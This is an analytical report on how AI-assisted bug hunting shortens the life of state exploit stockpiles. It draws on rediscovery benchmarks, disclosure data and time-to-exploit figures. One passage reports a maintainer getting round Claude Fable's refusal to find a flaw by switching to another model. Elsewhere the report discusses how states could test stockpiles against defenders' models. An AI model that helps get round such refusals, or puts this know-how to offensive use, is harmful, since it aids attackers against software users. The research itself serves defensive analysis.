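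Attackers and defenders search the same pool of undiscovered flaws, so what defenders find affects how well attackers can restock. Suppose programmers add 100 usable flaws a year to a product. Defenders find any given flaw at a rate of 0.15 a year, close to RAND's figure, and attackers at a rate of 0.05. If vendors immediately fix what defenders find, the pool settles at 500 undiscovered flaws. Attackers then find 25 a year and hold a stockpile of about 167.

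If AI makes both sides search five times as fast, attackers at first find 125 flaws a year and lose 125, so their stockpile does not change. But as the pool shrinks towards 100 flaws, their finds fall back to 25 a year, while they still lose the same share of their stockpile each year. The stockpile falls to 138 after one year, 70 after three and eventually 33. An equal speed-up therefore hurts the holders of exploits in the long run, although they might notice little change in the first few months. If AI also led programmers to add flaws five times as fast, the stockpile would stay at 167.

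This example assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. In practice, when one tool can find no more flaws, another may still be able to find many. Lohn and Jackson describe a searcher's weekly discoveries as falling in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching. The total number of discoveries approaches a limit if α is greater than 1, but if α is less than 1 it keeps growing without one, at least until the real supply of flaws runs short.

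In past experiments, α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for all the participants in a bug-bounty programme combined. With α at 3, the formula implies that a fuzzer testing FFmpeg would never find more than about 43 bugs, however long it ran. The bounty hunters would find nearly 100 vulnerabilities in their first year and over 400 in ten years. The fuzzer and the bounty hunters searched different software, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Still, the fuzzer's ceiling helps explain how Mythos Preview could find a flaw in FFmpeg after years of fuzzing. If language models also reach a ceiling, an attacker with a different method could keep adding exploits to its stockpile by using flaws the models miss.

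### What the model leaves out

The model counts all exploits equally, but a single chain for a current phone may be worth more than a dozen exploits for home routers. Lifetimes also differ by product. Tierney and colleagues estimated averages of 126 days for desktop software, 268 days for industrial control systems, and 1,115 days for business network and email systems, though the last figure rests on only ten flaws. They measured from the last major release before discovery to the vendor's release of a fix, which leaves out the years a factory might take to install it.

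Rates can also jump. A new AI model may find many flaws in its first month and few in the next, and a yearly average doesn't show the month in which an owner loses half a stockpile. The owner may not notice a loss immediately, which delays replacement. The arithmetic also leaves out exploits that owners lose by using them.

### The quantities to measure

Four measurements would do most to show which view is right.

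- **Overlap between searchers** is the share of an attacker's flaws that defenders also find. It determines how much of the increase in discovery turns into a higher h. Ablon already called it a big unknown when presenting the RAND study in 2017, and rival states have good reason not to compare their stockpiles.
- **Depletion** would appear as fewer new finds for the same amount of searching with the same tool. A falling total alone is not enough, because people may simply have stopped looking. Faghani, whose own simulation uses invented data, suggests estimating the arrival of new flaws from how often a product changes and how many defects turn up after each release.
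- **Installation time** has to come from the kind of system that the exploit is meant for. An average over all computers says little about a power station.
- **Replacement time** should run from the loss of a capability to the point at which a new one is ready for the same target, including failed searches. AI laboratories can time the writing of an exploit, but only the agencies that hold stockpiles know how long the whole job takes.

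## Whether AI finds the same flaws that stockpiles hold

A vendor can fix thousands of flaws without disabling any stockpiled exploit. Each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued flaws), up from about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). A state that holds a Linux exploit loses it only if those fixes include the flaw the exploit uses.

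Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, of which 900 are easy for an AI scanner to find and 100 are hard. The vendor's scanner finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 455 in all. A state whose exploits were a random sample of the 1,000 would lose 45.5% of them, but a state that held only hard ones would lose 5%. In symbols, if defenders find flaw i with probability pᵢ, and the state independently holds it with probability qᵢ, the share of the stockpile that defenders find is roughly

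Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ

Public records give an idea of Σ pᵢ, the total number of flaws that defenders find. They contain nothing about q, because states keep their stockpiles secret. Researchers can only study a substitute for q, which is how often a second person or AI model finds a flaw that someone else has already found.

### Duplicate reports on the Linux security list

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's private security mailing list almost impossible to manage. He blamed "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same flaws with the same tools, in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that the flaw had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

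The Linux kernel's developers now require anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI to treat it as public, though the finder should withhold the code that triggers it. *Security bugs*, in the kernel's documentation, explains that several researchers regularly find such a flaw at around the same time, often on the same day.

As Lbath and colleagues point out, coordinated disclosure can safely give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. That was a reasonable assumption when RAND put the rate of independent rediscovery at under 6% a year. Two parties found Heartbleed independently within days of each other, and this now seems to be routine for flaws that AI finds in the kernel.

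Neither Torvalds nor the documentation gives a rate, and some of the duplicates are weak evidence of overlap. A person who reports a flaw that somebody fixed a month ago has probably scanned an old version. Most reports to the list also describe ordinary bugs that no attacker could use. Duplicate reports of unfixed flaws are more convincing, because the list is private and the people reporting them could not have copied from one another.

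Duplicate AI findings show only that similar searches give similar results. Fifty people running the same model on the same code are conducting something closer to one thorough search than to fifty different ones. A state that finds a kernel flaw with a popular AI model should expect others to find it within days, but people using that model are less likely to find a flaw that the state's researchers discovered another way.

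A side effect of the new rule is that an exploit can lose its secrecy before a fix exists, once an AI user reports the flaw. The documentation also discourages unimportant reports about neglected code, such as drivers for very old hardware that almost nobody uses, though a factory could be one of the few remaining users.

### When a rumour is enough

Other searchers sometimes start with a clue, such as a patch under discussion. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion, his website was receiving requests with disguised file paths, a common way to get files that a server should not release. Such discussions normally take a few days, with a release in a week or two, according to the account quoted in Willison (2026).

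Those attackers could read the patch, but Madhavapeddy then had his own AI agents look for a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, and they found it. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable had refused the task. In a passage reproduced in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he wrote that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch.

This is one maintainer's experience with code he knows well, and he doesn't say how many attempts failed. Still, a hint should help a lot, because an agent told the component and the type of mistake can focus on a few files, while a general search has to consider every type of mistake everywhere. Google's Big Sleep also started with a few clues when it found the SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use.

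An unused exploit for a component nobody is discussing produces no rumours. The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know its rough outline, such as brokers, contractors and allied agencies, and with every test on a live network. A public fix for a similar flaw in the same component may also be enough of a hint for others to find the flaw. States have always had to protect the details of an exploit, and they may now also have to hide that they have one for a particular product.

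### Ten cheap models and 95 known flaws

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured rediscovery directly. The researchers work for AISLE, the security company whose AI system has been credited with more than 280 CVEs, and they used 95 of those flaws, drawn from eight open-source projects. Four are C programs or libraries (OpenSSL, GnuTLS, curl and the Apache web server). The others are web software in PHP or JavaScript, including a medical records system. For each project, the researchers restored a version that still contained the flaws.

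Ten inexpensive models then tried to find them. Five were open-weight, and five were the small versions that AI companies sell alongside their best models. In each run, a model read the relevant files and reported up to five possible flaws, and several rounds of automatic review removed the weak reports. Every model made eight attempts at each flaw, four with a short briefing about the program and four without, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model judged the reports and gave credit only if a report identified the same code, cause, method of attack and consequence as the original discovery.

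The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four runs, and the weakest found 38. All the runs together found 85. In the runs with a briefing, the results differed sharply by programming language.

| Language | Flaws | Median model found | Best model found | Found by at least one model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 (81%) | 24 (100%) | 24 | 0 |
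| PHP | 26 | 16.5 (63%) | 19 (73%) | 24 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 (31%) | 28 (62%) | 36 | 9 |

The models were worse at finding flaws in C, even when the type of mistake was the same. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw involving logins or permissions, but only 3.0 found each such flaw in C. The researchers suspect that in a web application, the code that receives an outsider's input and the code that uses it are usually in one place. In a large C program, the danger may depend on a value that many earlier steps have changed, so a model reading a few files lacks the evidence. Operating systems, network equipment software and encryption libraries are largely written in C, and an intelligence agency would want exploits for all of them.

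The task was easier than a real search because the researchers told the models which files to examine, one to seven per flaw, with a median of 911 lines. A defender scanning an entire operating system has to find the right file first. The flaws were also public before the test, so the models may have seen some of them in training. No person checked the automatic judge's decisions. AISLE sells AI security tools and has an interest in showing that they work with cheap models.

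But the researchers deliberately left out the most capable models. A vendor with a frontier model and a large budget would probably have found some of the ten flaws that every cheap model missed, since AISLE's system had found all ten.

### How much one scan misses

Running the same model on the same code twice doesn't give the same list of flaws. In HoF-Bench, a single run found on average 68% of the flaws the same model found across four runs. When a model found a flaw in one run, it usually missed it in at least one of the other three.

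Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested this on flaws that no model could have read about. They chose a program that passes requests to language models, and whose flaws were not public at the time. They tested 24 setups, each combining a model with the software that runs it, and ran each setup twice. To compare the two runs they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one:

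J = found in both / found in either

If two runs each find 60 flaws and 40 of these are the same, they find 80 different flaws between them, and J is 40/80, or 0.5. J is 0 when the two lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Across the 24 setups, J ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

These figures look different when one run belongs to a state and the other to a vendor. If both runs find the same number of flaws, the vendor's run will include a share of the state's finds equal to

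2J / (1 + J)

That works out to 52% at one end of the range and 91% at the other. A state that scanned this program and kept every flaw it found could therefore lose more than half of them if a vendor ran one scan with the same setup. RAND's annual collision rate for secret exploits was about a tenth of the lower figure. The figures measure different things, since most of the flaws in the scan would never have become exploits, but they suggest that a stockpile replenished with a popular model would not last long.

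A vendor that uses several models finds still more. The 48 runs found 265 different security flaws. The best setup, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model, and other runs on the same code found 65 more defects, some of them ordinary bugs, that all 48 runs had missed. Simecek and colleagues also found that using different models helped more than repeating runs of one. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws in their study for $66, while four runs of the best model found 65 for $128.

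AI models find some flaws consistently when they scan the same code repeatedly. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models in five configurations scan ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner sold by their company, Snyk. Of the 158 model findings that the conventional scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. The other 161 findings were much less consistent, and 80 of them appeared in only one run. Many of those may have been false alarms, in which case their inconsistency exaggerates how often a model misses a real flaw.

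AI agents attacking phone apps also often found the same few flaws. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five agents attack 13 Android applications and traced the successful attacks to 19 flaws. Three of those flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and four were found by all five agents. But in the runs without source code, three of the agents each found a flaw that no other agent found.

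There seems to be a core of flaws that almost any model finds, and a much larger group that a given scan may or may not find. An exploit that relies on the second group is safer from any one scan, but it lasts only if every scan misses the flaw. If each scan has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, ten independent scans have a 65% chance and fifty have a 99.5% chance. Real scans are less independent than that, because Simecek and colleagues found that repeated runs of a model agree more than chance would predict. If one run misses a flaw, the next is more likely to miss it too.

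Repeating a scan does not help if the search never reaches the flaw. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that uses rules to choose which code a language model examines. Ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. The scanned version contained 21 flaws that people later disclosed, and only five of those ever reached the model. Eight of the others were types of flaw for which the system had no rule, so more scans would not have found them.

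When thousands of people are scanning the same software, even a flaw that a single scan is unlikely to find will not last long. A durable exploit therefore needs a flaw that every tool in use is almost certain to miss.

### From flaws that AI has found to flaws that states hold

An AI system had already found each of the 95 flaws in HoF-Bench, and the 265 in the other study also came from AI scans. Neither set can show how many flaws AI never finds, and that number is unknown. If the eight projects in HoF-Bench contained another 95 flaws that no model could detect, the models' combined score would fall from 89% to 45%.

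Expert teams found the flaws in a state's stockpile, often over months, and kept the ones they thought others would miss. Many are in commercial products whose source code is secret. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in open-source web applications could be much worse at finding these.

Secret source code protects stockpiled exploits less than it used to. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that AI agents found 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers from the compiled programs alone, and Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards for them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) found that one way of organising AI agents worked on Windows drivers, the core of Apple's operating systems and device firmware, as well as on Linux. The Android agents found 12 flaws with only a scrambled version of each app and 17 with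 the source as well. Secrecy hinders only outside researchers, so it protects an exploit best when the vendor isn't searching for flaws.

According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), AI developers concentrate their searches on flaws that a program can confirm automatically, such as memory errors. This is a more persistent obstacle to finding stockpiled flaws, because a careful exploit developer could avoid those types and look for mistakes in a program's logic. Manual analysis often found different flaws from fuzzing, and it may also find different ones from AI.

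States can also test their own stockpiles. An agency can run open-weight models on its own computers, so that no AI company sees what it is doing, and note which of its stockpiled flaws the models find in the software it targets. If it uses those flaws first, the ones left will be unusually hard for such models to find. Even without testing, stockpiles would come to hold more of these flaws, because the exploits that survive a year of AI scanning are the ones that AI is bad at finding.

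Other kinds of selection also make stockpiled flaws more likely to be found than ordinary ones. States want serious, remotely reachable flaws in widely used software, and defenders look for the same kind. Anthropic's procedure, for instance, starts with the files that handle data from the internet. AISLE says in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that it chose OpenSSL because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in existence. A spy might once have taken that history of audits as a reason to expect an OpenSSL exploit to last.

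A flaw's age also gives less assurance that it will stay undiscovered. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in Linux, one of which had gone unnoticed for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes a talk in which he said he had never found a flaw of that kind before. Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in the public records of 2026, in which people reported severe flaws at least ten years old several times more often than before. The records cannot show whether any state was holding these flaws.

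When states use AI to restock, their new exploits will rely on the flaws that AI finds most readily, which defenders' AI is also most likely to find. The rediscovery experiments are a fairly good guide to how these exploits will fare, but a poor guide to the older ones that experts found by hand. A single expiry rate for a whole stockpile would hide the difference between the two groups.

### When one side has the better model

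The overlap could be much smaller if a state's model is better than the ones defenders use. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) linked six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg to Mythos Preview and tested whether publicly available models could find them. Each model had three attempts at each flaw and received the file or files containing it.

GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, covering two of the six flaws. The model that David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. The Claude and Kimi results are weak evidence about 2026 models, because the paper's identifiers for them belong to versions from May and July 2025. The GPT-5.5 result is better evidence. When GPT-5.5 failed, it had usually settled too early on other suspicious code in the same file.

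Three short attempts, compared with the thousand runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD, are too few to show whether a flaw is beyond GPT-5.5 or just takes more attempts to find. If the model had a 1% chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw in each independent attempt, it would have only a 3% chance of finding it in three attempts, but would almost certainly find it in a thousand. If the flaw is beyond the model, that would favor a state with a better private model, since defenders with a weaker one could examine the right file and still miss the flaw.

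The flaw that GPT-5.5 found in all three attempts was in FreeBSD. It is more useful to a spy than the OpenBSD flaw, which no model found. It was also the simplest of the six, because the program copies data of a length the attacker chooses into a space of fixed size. One example proves little, but this one illustrates that a flaw's value to an attacker is separate from how hard it is to find.

How much a better model helps may depend on the software. On the web program that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 security flaws per run, against 86.5 for GPT-5.5 and 76.5 for Claude Opus 5. Flaws found there with an expensive model therefore seem little more likely to stay secret. The models differed more clearly on the large C programs in the other two studies, so a private lead in model capability would probably matter most for that kind of software.

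Such a lead is also temporary. An exploit that only one state's model can find stays usable until defenders get a model that can find it too and then install a fix. If defenders took four months to catch up, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, and another five to install the fix, the exploit would last about nine months. This assumes they rescan the right code as soon as they have the new model, which they may not do for neglected software.

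Sometimes the vendor has a better model than the state does, as many vendors did in the first months of Project Glasswing. A state that had tested its stockpile against public models would then have overestimated how safe its exploits were from discovery, and might not have learned of the error until the vendor released fixes.

### How someone could measure the overlap

Agencies that hold exploits could test this themselves by running the models that defenders use on the software their exploits target, without hints about the file or the type of flaw, and counting how many of their own flaws turn up. To be realistic, the test would need several models, many runs of each, and a strict rule for deciding whether a report describes the same flaw. A modest stockpile would be enough. If the models found 30 of 100 exploits, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 40%, which is narrow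 enough to distinguish a mostly safe stockpile from a mostly exposed one. An agency could publish the percentage without naming any product, though it has little reason to tell its rivals.

RAND's collection would allow a similar test outside government, if its owner agreed. Exploits still unknown to the public would be the most useful, because no model can have been trained on descriptions of them. Researchers could give each model the old version of the software and see which flaws it found. The flaws would come from a single team and predate the AI era, but existing experiments reveal least about that part of a stockpile.

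When a vendor discovers an attack that uses a zero-day, it could check whether its AI scans had already reported the flaw and, if not, whether a new scan of the unpatched version finds it. A sample of these caught exploits would leave out any that remain unused or undetected, which also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the number of zero-days found each year.

Bug trackers could provide the evidence that is easiest to collect. If projects recorded whether each finder had used AI, anyone could calculate how often AI users independently report a flaw that a person had already found without it. This rate would be better evidence about stockpiles than the duplicates on the Linux list, which mostly show AI users finding the same flaws as one another. The data would have to cover different kinds of software, since a high rate for JavaScript would be of little help in predicting how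 long an exploit for a C program will last. It would still exclude flaws found by rival intelligence services.

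## What disclosure and attack records show so far

No agency has published a test of its own stockpile, so outsiders have to rely on public records of disclosed flaws and detected attacks. These records don't show unused exploits. When a vendor fixes the flaw behind one, the fix looks like any other, and only the owner knows that it has lost an exploit. The records can still show whether defenders are removing more of the flaws that states want, and whether attackers are using fewer of them.

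### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing gave some firms Mythos Preview months before others could use anything similar. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London in November 2026, compares the two groups. The firms with access were the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic's rules barred those firms from all its models throughout. As a check, Mosk also compared them with 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle and Intel. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

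Mosk counted the flaws disclosed in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026 and fitted the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is a firm's count for the month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than Tenda, and the month effect accounts for changes shared by all firms. β measures how much more disclosures grew at the firms with access. The estimate was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. A typical Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month before it got access and disclosed about 36 more a month afterward.

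The increase against the 26 other firms was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Mosk's monthly averages for individual firms show that the growth was uneven.

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (access) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google (access) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple (access) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
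| Palo Alto Networks (access) | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe (not a launch partner) | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei (barred) | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Tenda (barred) | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle's growth after June exceeded that of any firm in the first group, either because it joined the programme or because it used other tools. The Glasswing firms, unlike the Chinese firms, could also use Claude Opus 4.6 from February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, though which model found a flaw matters little to a state that has just lost its exploit.

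The extra flaws included many that a state would want. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures roughly doubled both for flaws that an outsider could exploit remotely without a password and for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. At these firms, exploits based on such logic errors now seem less safe from discovery than they once did.

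Most of the increase does not appear to come from a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Finds credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, while reports from outsiders roughly tripled.

Vendors also did not become slower at fixing the flaws that outsiders reported to them through the Zero Day Initiative. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass other people's fixes on to their users. But these figures cover only flaws that had reached the end of the disclosure process. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Exploits that relied on the undisclosed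 flaws may still have been working.

The programme also seems to have changed where outside researchers searched. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of that fall may reflect a drift that began before the launch. If the shift is real, exploits for less heavily searched products are also at greater risk of discovery, even where the vendor has no advanced model of its own.

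Disclosures grew unevenly across countries. The surge put Windows exploits at much greater risk than exploits for Huawei products, so states that spy on users of American software probably lost more than states that spy on users of Chinese software. This assumes that Chinese firms were not fixing flaws without publishing them. Mosk found no sign of a change in Chinese disclosure practice, but public databases do not include unpublished flaws.

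### More flaws, and older ones

The increase extends well beyond Glasswing. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six organisations that issue CVE numbers, including GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, accounted for two-thirds of the annual increase, but the number of records rose for every class of flaw.

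The share of new flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it still rose with the mix of issuers held fixed. It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI, because most records don't mention any tool. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4 to 2.8% of records name an AI system as the finder, which is therefore a minimum.

The figures on old flaws are the most relevant to stockpiles because long-lived exploits depend on them. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as numerous as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues found increases in that range in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

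If the expiry rate of stockpiled exploits had risen by the same factor, RAND's mean life of 6.9 years would fall to between 7 and 14 months. This is hypothetical, because nobody knows whether states hold flaws like these. The age data are also incomplete, because the researchers could date most Linux kernel flaws but only 2 to 3% of the others. Most of the increase in old flaws came from the general increase in reports. Among flaws with a known age, the share that were old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

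### Are the flaws running out?

How much a surge of fixes hurts attackers depends on how many flaws remain. In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left for attackers to find, and a thorough search could make replacements scarce. If they are plentiful, a state that loses one exploit can find another flaw nearby.

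Dan Geer, of the intelligence community's investment firm In-Q-Tel, took up the same question that year. As MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* recalls, Geer asked whether you can count vulnerabilities the way you might count frogs in a pond. Biologists count frogs by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If the first catch has n₁ frogs, the second has n₂, and m of the second batch carry a mark, the estimated population is

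N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two scans of a program each find 60 flaws, with 40 in common. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 40, or 90 flaws. The scans found 80 different flaws, so about 10 would remain. But the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. If both scans use similar models, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It will also leave out any flaws that neither model can detect, and a careful state would try to stockpile those.

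Lbath and colleagues note that older studies disagree about whether mature software runs out of flaws. In 2005 Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that it does, but a year later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that flaws in OpenBSD were becoming scarcer. Both findings could be right, since few projects have received as much attention as OpenBSD.

In June 2026 MTS argued that the first Glasswing results favoured the sparse view. If flaws were practically infinite, Mythos Preview should have found something like a thousand 27-year-old bugs in OpenBSD, but Anthropic had announced one. The several hundred flaws in Firefox also looked to MTS like a large but limited supply, in which each flaw is a little harder to find than the last. The argument is suggestive, but the number of flaws found in a first search can't show how many remain, because it depends on how long people look and what the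 model can recognise. MTS proposed a better test, seeing how the next generation of models does on code that earlier models have searched.

The later records don't show the supply of undiscovered flaws running out. Microsoft and Google had Mythos Preview from the start, yet they disclosed more than twice as many flaws a month from June to September as in April and May. Disclosures across all software were still rising in October. These increases don't rule out a shrinking supply, because searching was also increasing and vendors publish some flaws months after finding them.

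Counting flaws per finder roughly adjusts for effort. Among records that credit a finder, there were 2.6 times as many distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, but only 2.1 times as many records, so the number of flaws per finder fell by about a fifth. A more likely reason than scarcity is that many finders were newcomers, who would tend to find fewer flaws each even if the supply were unlimited, though the drop might be an early sign of scarcity.

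Some practitioners expect the surge to pass once AI has searched existing code, while others think fixing bugs one at a time will never catch up. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario, based partly on what happened after projects first adopted fuzzing and audits, in which discoveries take between 10 months and two years to fall by half after their peak. Until discoveries decline, an attacker's existing exploits are expiring faster, but there are evidently still plenty of flaws to exploit instead.

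### Why a smaller share of flaws was under attack

If AI were taking exploits away from attackers, they should be using fewer zero-days against the firms doing the searching. Mosk's analysis of known attacks, catalogued by CISA and the security firm VulnCheck, at first seems to show such a drop. Before the launch, attackers were already using about 1.2% of the Glasswing firms' flaws when the firms disclosed them. Afterwards that share fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the 26 others.

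The number of exploited flaws, however, did not change by a statistically detectable amount. The share fell mainly because more flaws were disclosed. Suppose a vendor discloses 1,000 flaws a year and attackers are already using 12 of them, or 1.2%. If an AI system then finds another 1,200 that nobody is using, the vendor discloses 2,200 and the share under attack drops to 0.55%, but attackers still have the same 12 exploits. A 120% increase in disclosures would by itself cut the share by 55%. Mosk's estimate of a 70% fall is too imprecise to distinguish from that, since its 95% confidence interval includes falls as small as about 12%.

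Comparing only flaws of similar type and severity does not solve the problem, because many zero-days become public when somebody notices an attack, whereas vendors can find flaws by scanning their code before any attack is noticed. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. Mosk recognises this and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

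The unchanged number is not strong evidence that attackers kept their exploits, either. Mosk could test it only against the 26 non-Chinese firms, so the comparison includes just two months after the launch. The Glasswing firms together have about four zero-days a month. The best estimate is a 29% fall, but the 95% interval implied by the standard error runs from a 73% fall to an 84% rise, so the comparison could easily miss a large loss of usable zero-days.

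An effect could also appear later, because attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before Glasswing began. A stockpile would delay it further. A state that has 20 exploits for a company's products and uses four a year could lose half of them and continue at the same rate for two and a half years, as long as it lost no more. Attacks also take time to detect. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. If that average still holds, many attacks that began in the summer of 2026 would become known only in 2027.

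Attackers seem to have ignored most of the additional flaws even after they became public. These flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard measure of severity, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 other firms. Detected attacks did not rise as well, which Mosk interprets as a sign that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws.

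Attackers use some of the flaws AI finds. An AI agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). If a state had been stockpiling that flaw, it would have lost the secret and had to compete with other attackers before every customer had installed the fix.

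### Has the time to exploit turned negative?

Security companies often cite the time to exploit, the delay between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it. Google's Mandiant estimates that attacks in 2018 and 2019 began an average of 63 days after the vendor released a fix. The average had dropped to 5 days by 2023, and in 2025 it was minus 7, meaning that the average attack began a week before there was a fix.

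Lbath and colleagues found no such trend. They studied flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of the CVE record's publication. The median delay from publication to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA had listed 24 to 30% of these flaws by the day the record was published. VulnCheck also found no change in the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of disclosure.

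The two main estimates measure different things.

| | Mandiant | Lbath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the vendor releases a fix | When the CVE record appears |
| Clock stops | At the first observed attack | When CISA lists the flaw |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Latest data | 2025 | Records published up to mid-July 2026 |

The average time from fix to first attack can be positive or negative depending on whether it is a mean or a median. If attackers start using nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days but the median is 5. A few long-running espionage campaigns could therefore make Mandiant's figure negative even if most attacks still come after the fix. Those campaigns would hardly affect VulnCheck's measure, which counts whether an attack began by the day of disclosure, regardless of how much earlier.

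CISA also lists a flaw only after attacks on it have begun. If attackers started on the first day instead of the third but CISA still added the flaw on the fourth, its records would show no change. The measured delay also depends on which products people monitor. In Mosk's data for flaws published before the launch, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 0 days for the Glasswing firms, 6 for the 26 other large firms and 175 for the Chinese firms. This is probably because people are slower to detect attacks on Chinese routers and cameras than attacks on Windows, not because those attacks start half a year later.

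The 2026 models can't have caused the decline in Mandiant's figures. The mean had already fallen to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, and Mandiant (2026) based its latest figures on investigations of attacks during 2025. There is no clear acceleration in the 2026 data either. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Laboratory tests have shown that models can turn fixes into exploits within hours, but attackers either aren't doing this on a large scale or are doing it in ways that the catalogues don't record.

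The dispute over time to exploit matters less for stockpiles than its prominence suggests, because that time is counted from when a flaw or its fix becomes public, while shelf life is counted from when an exploit is ready. An exploit could work in secret for six years and still have a time to exploit of minus one day, if its owner first used it the day before the fix. The figure does indicate how soon an owner can expect others to exploit the flaw once it is public.

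### What a rise in zero-days could mean

Google's counts of exploited flaws run through August, so they cover more of the period since Mythos Preview appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18, and the monthly average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11.

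Subtracting one figure from the other suggests that exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to nearly 7. Most of the growth was therefore in attacks on flaws that were already public, which AI can help attackers study. Google's researchers likewise attributed the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

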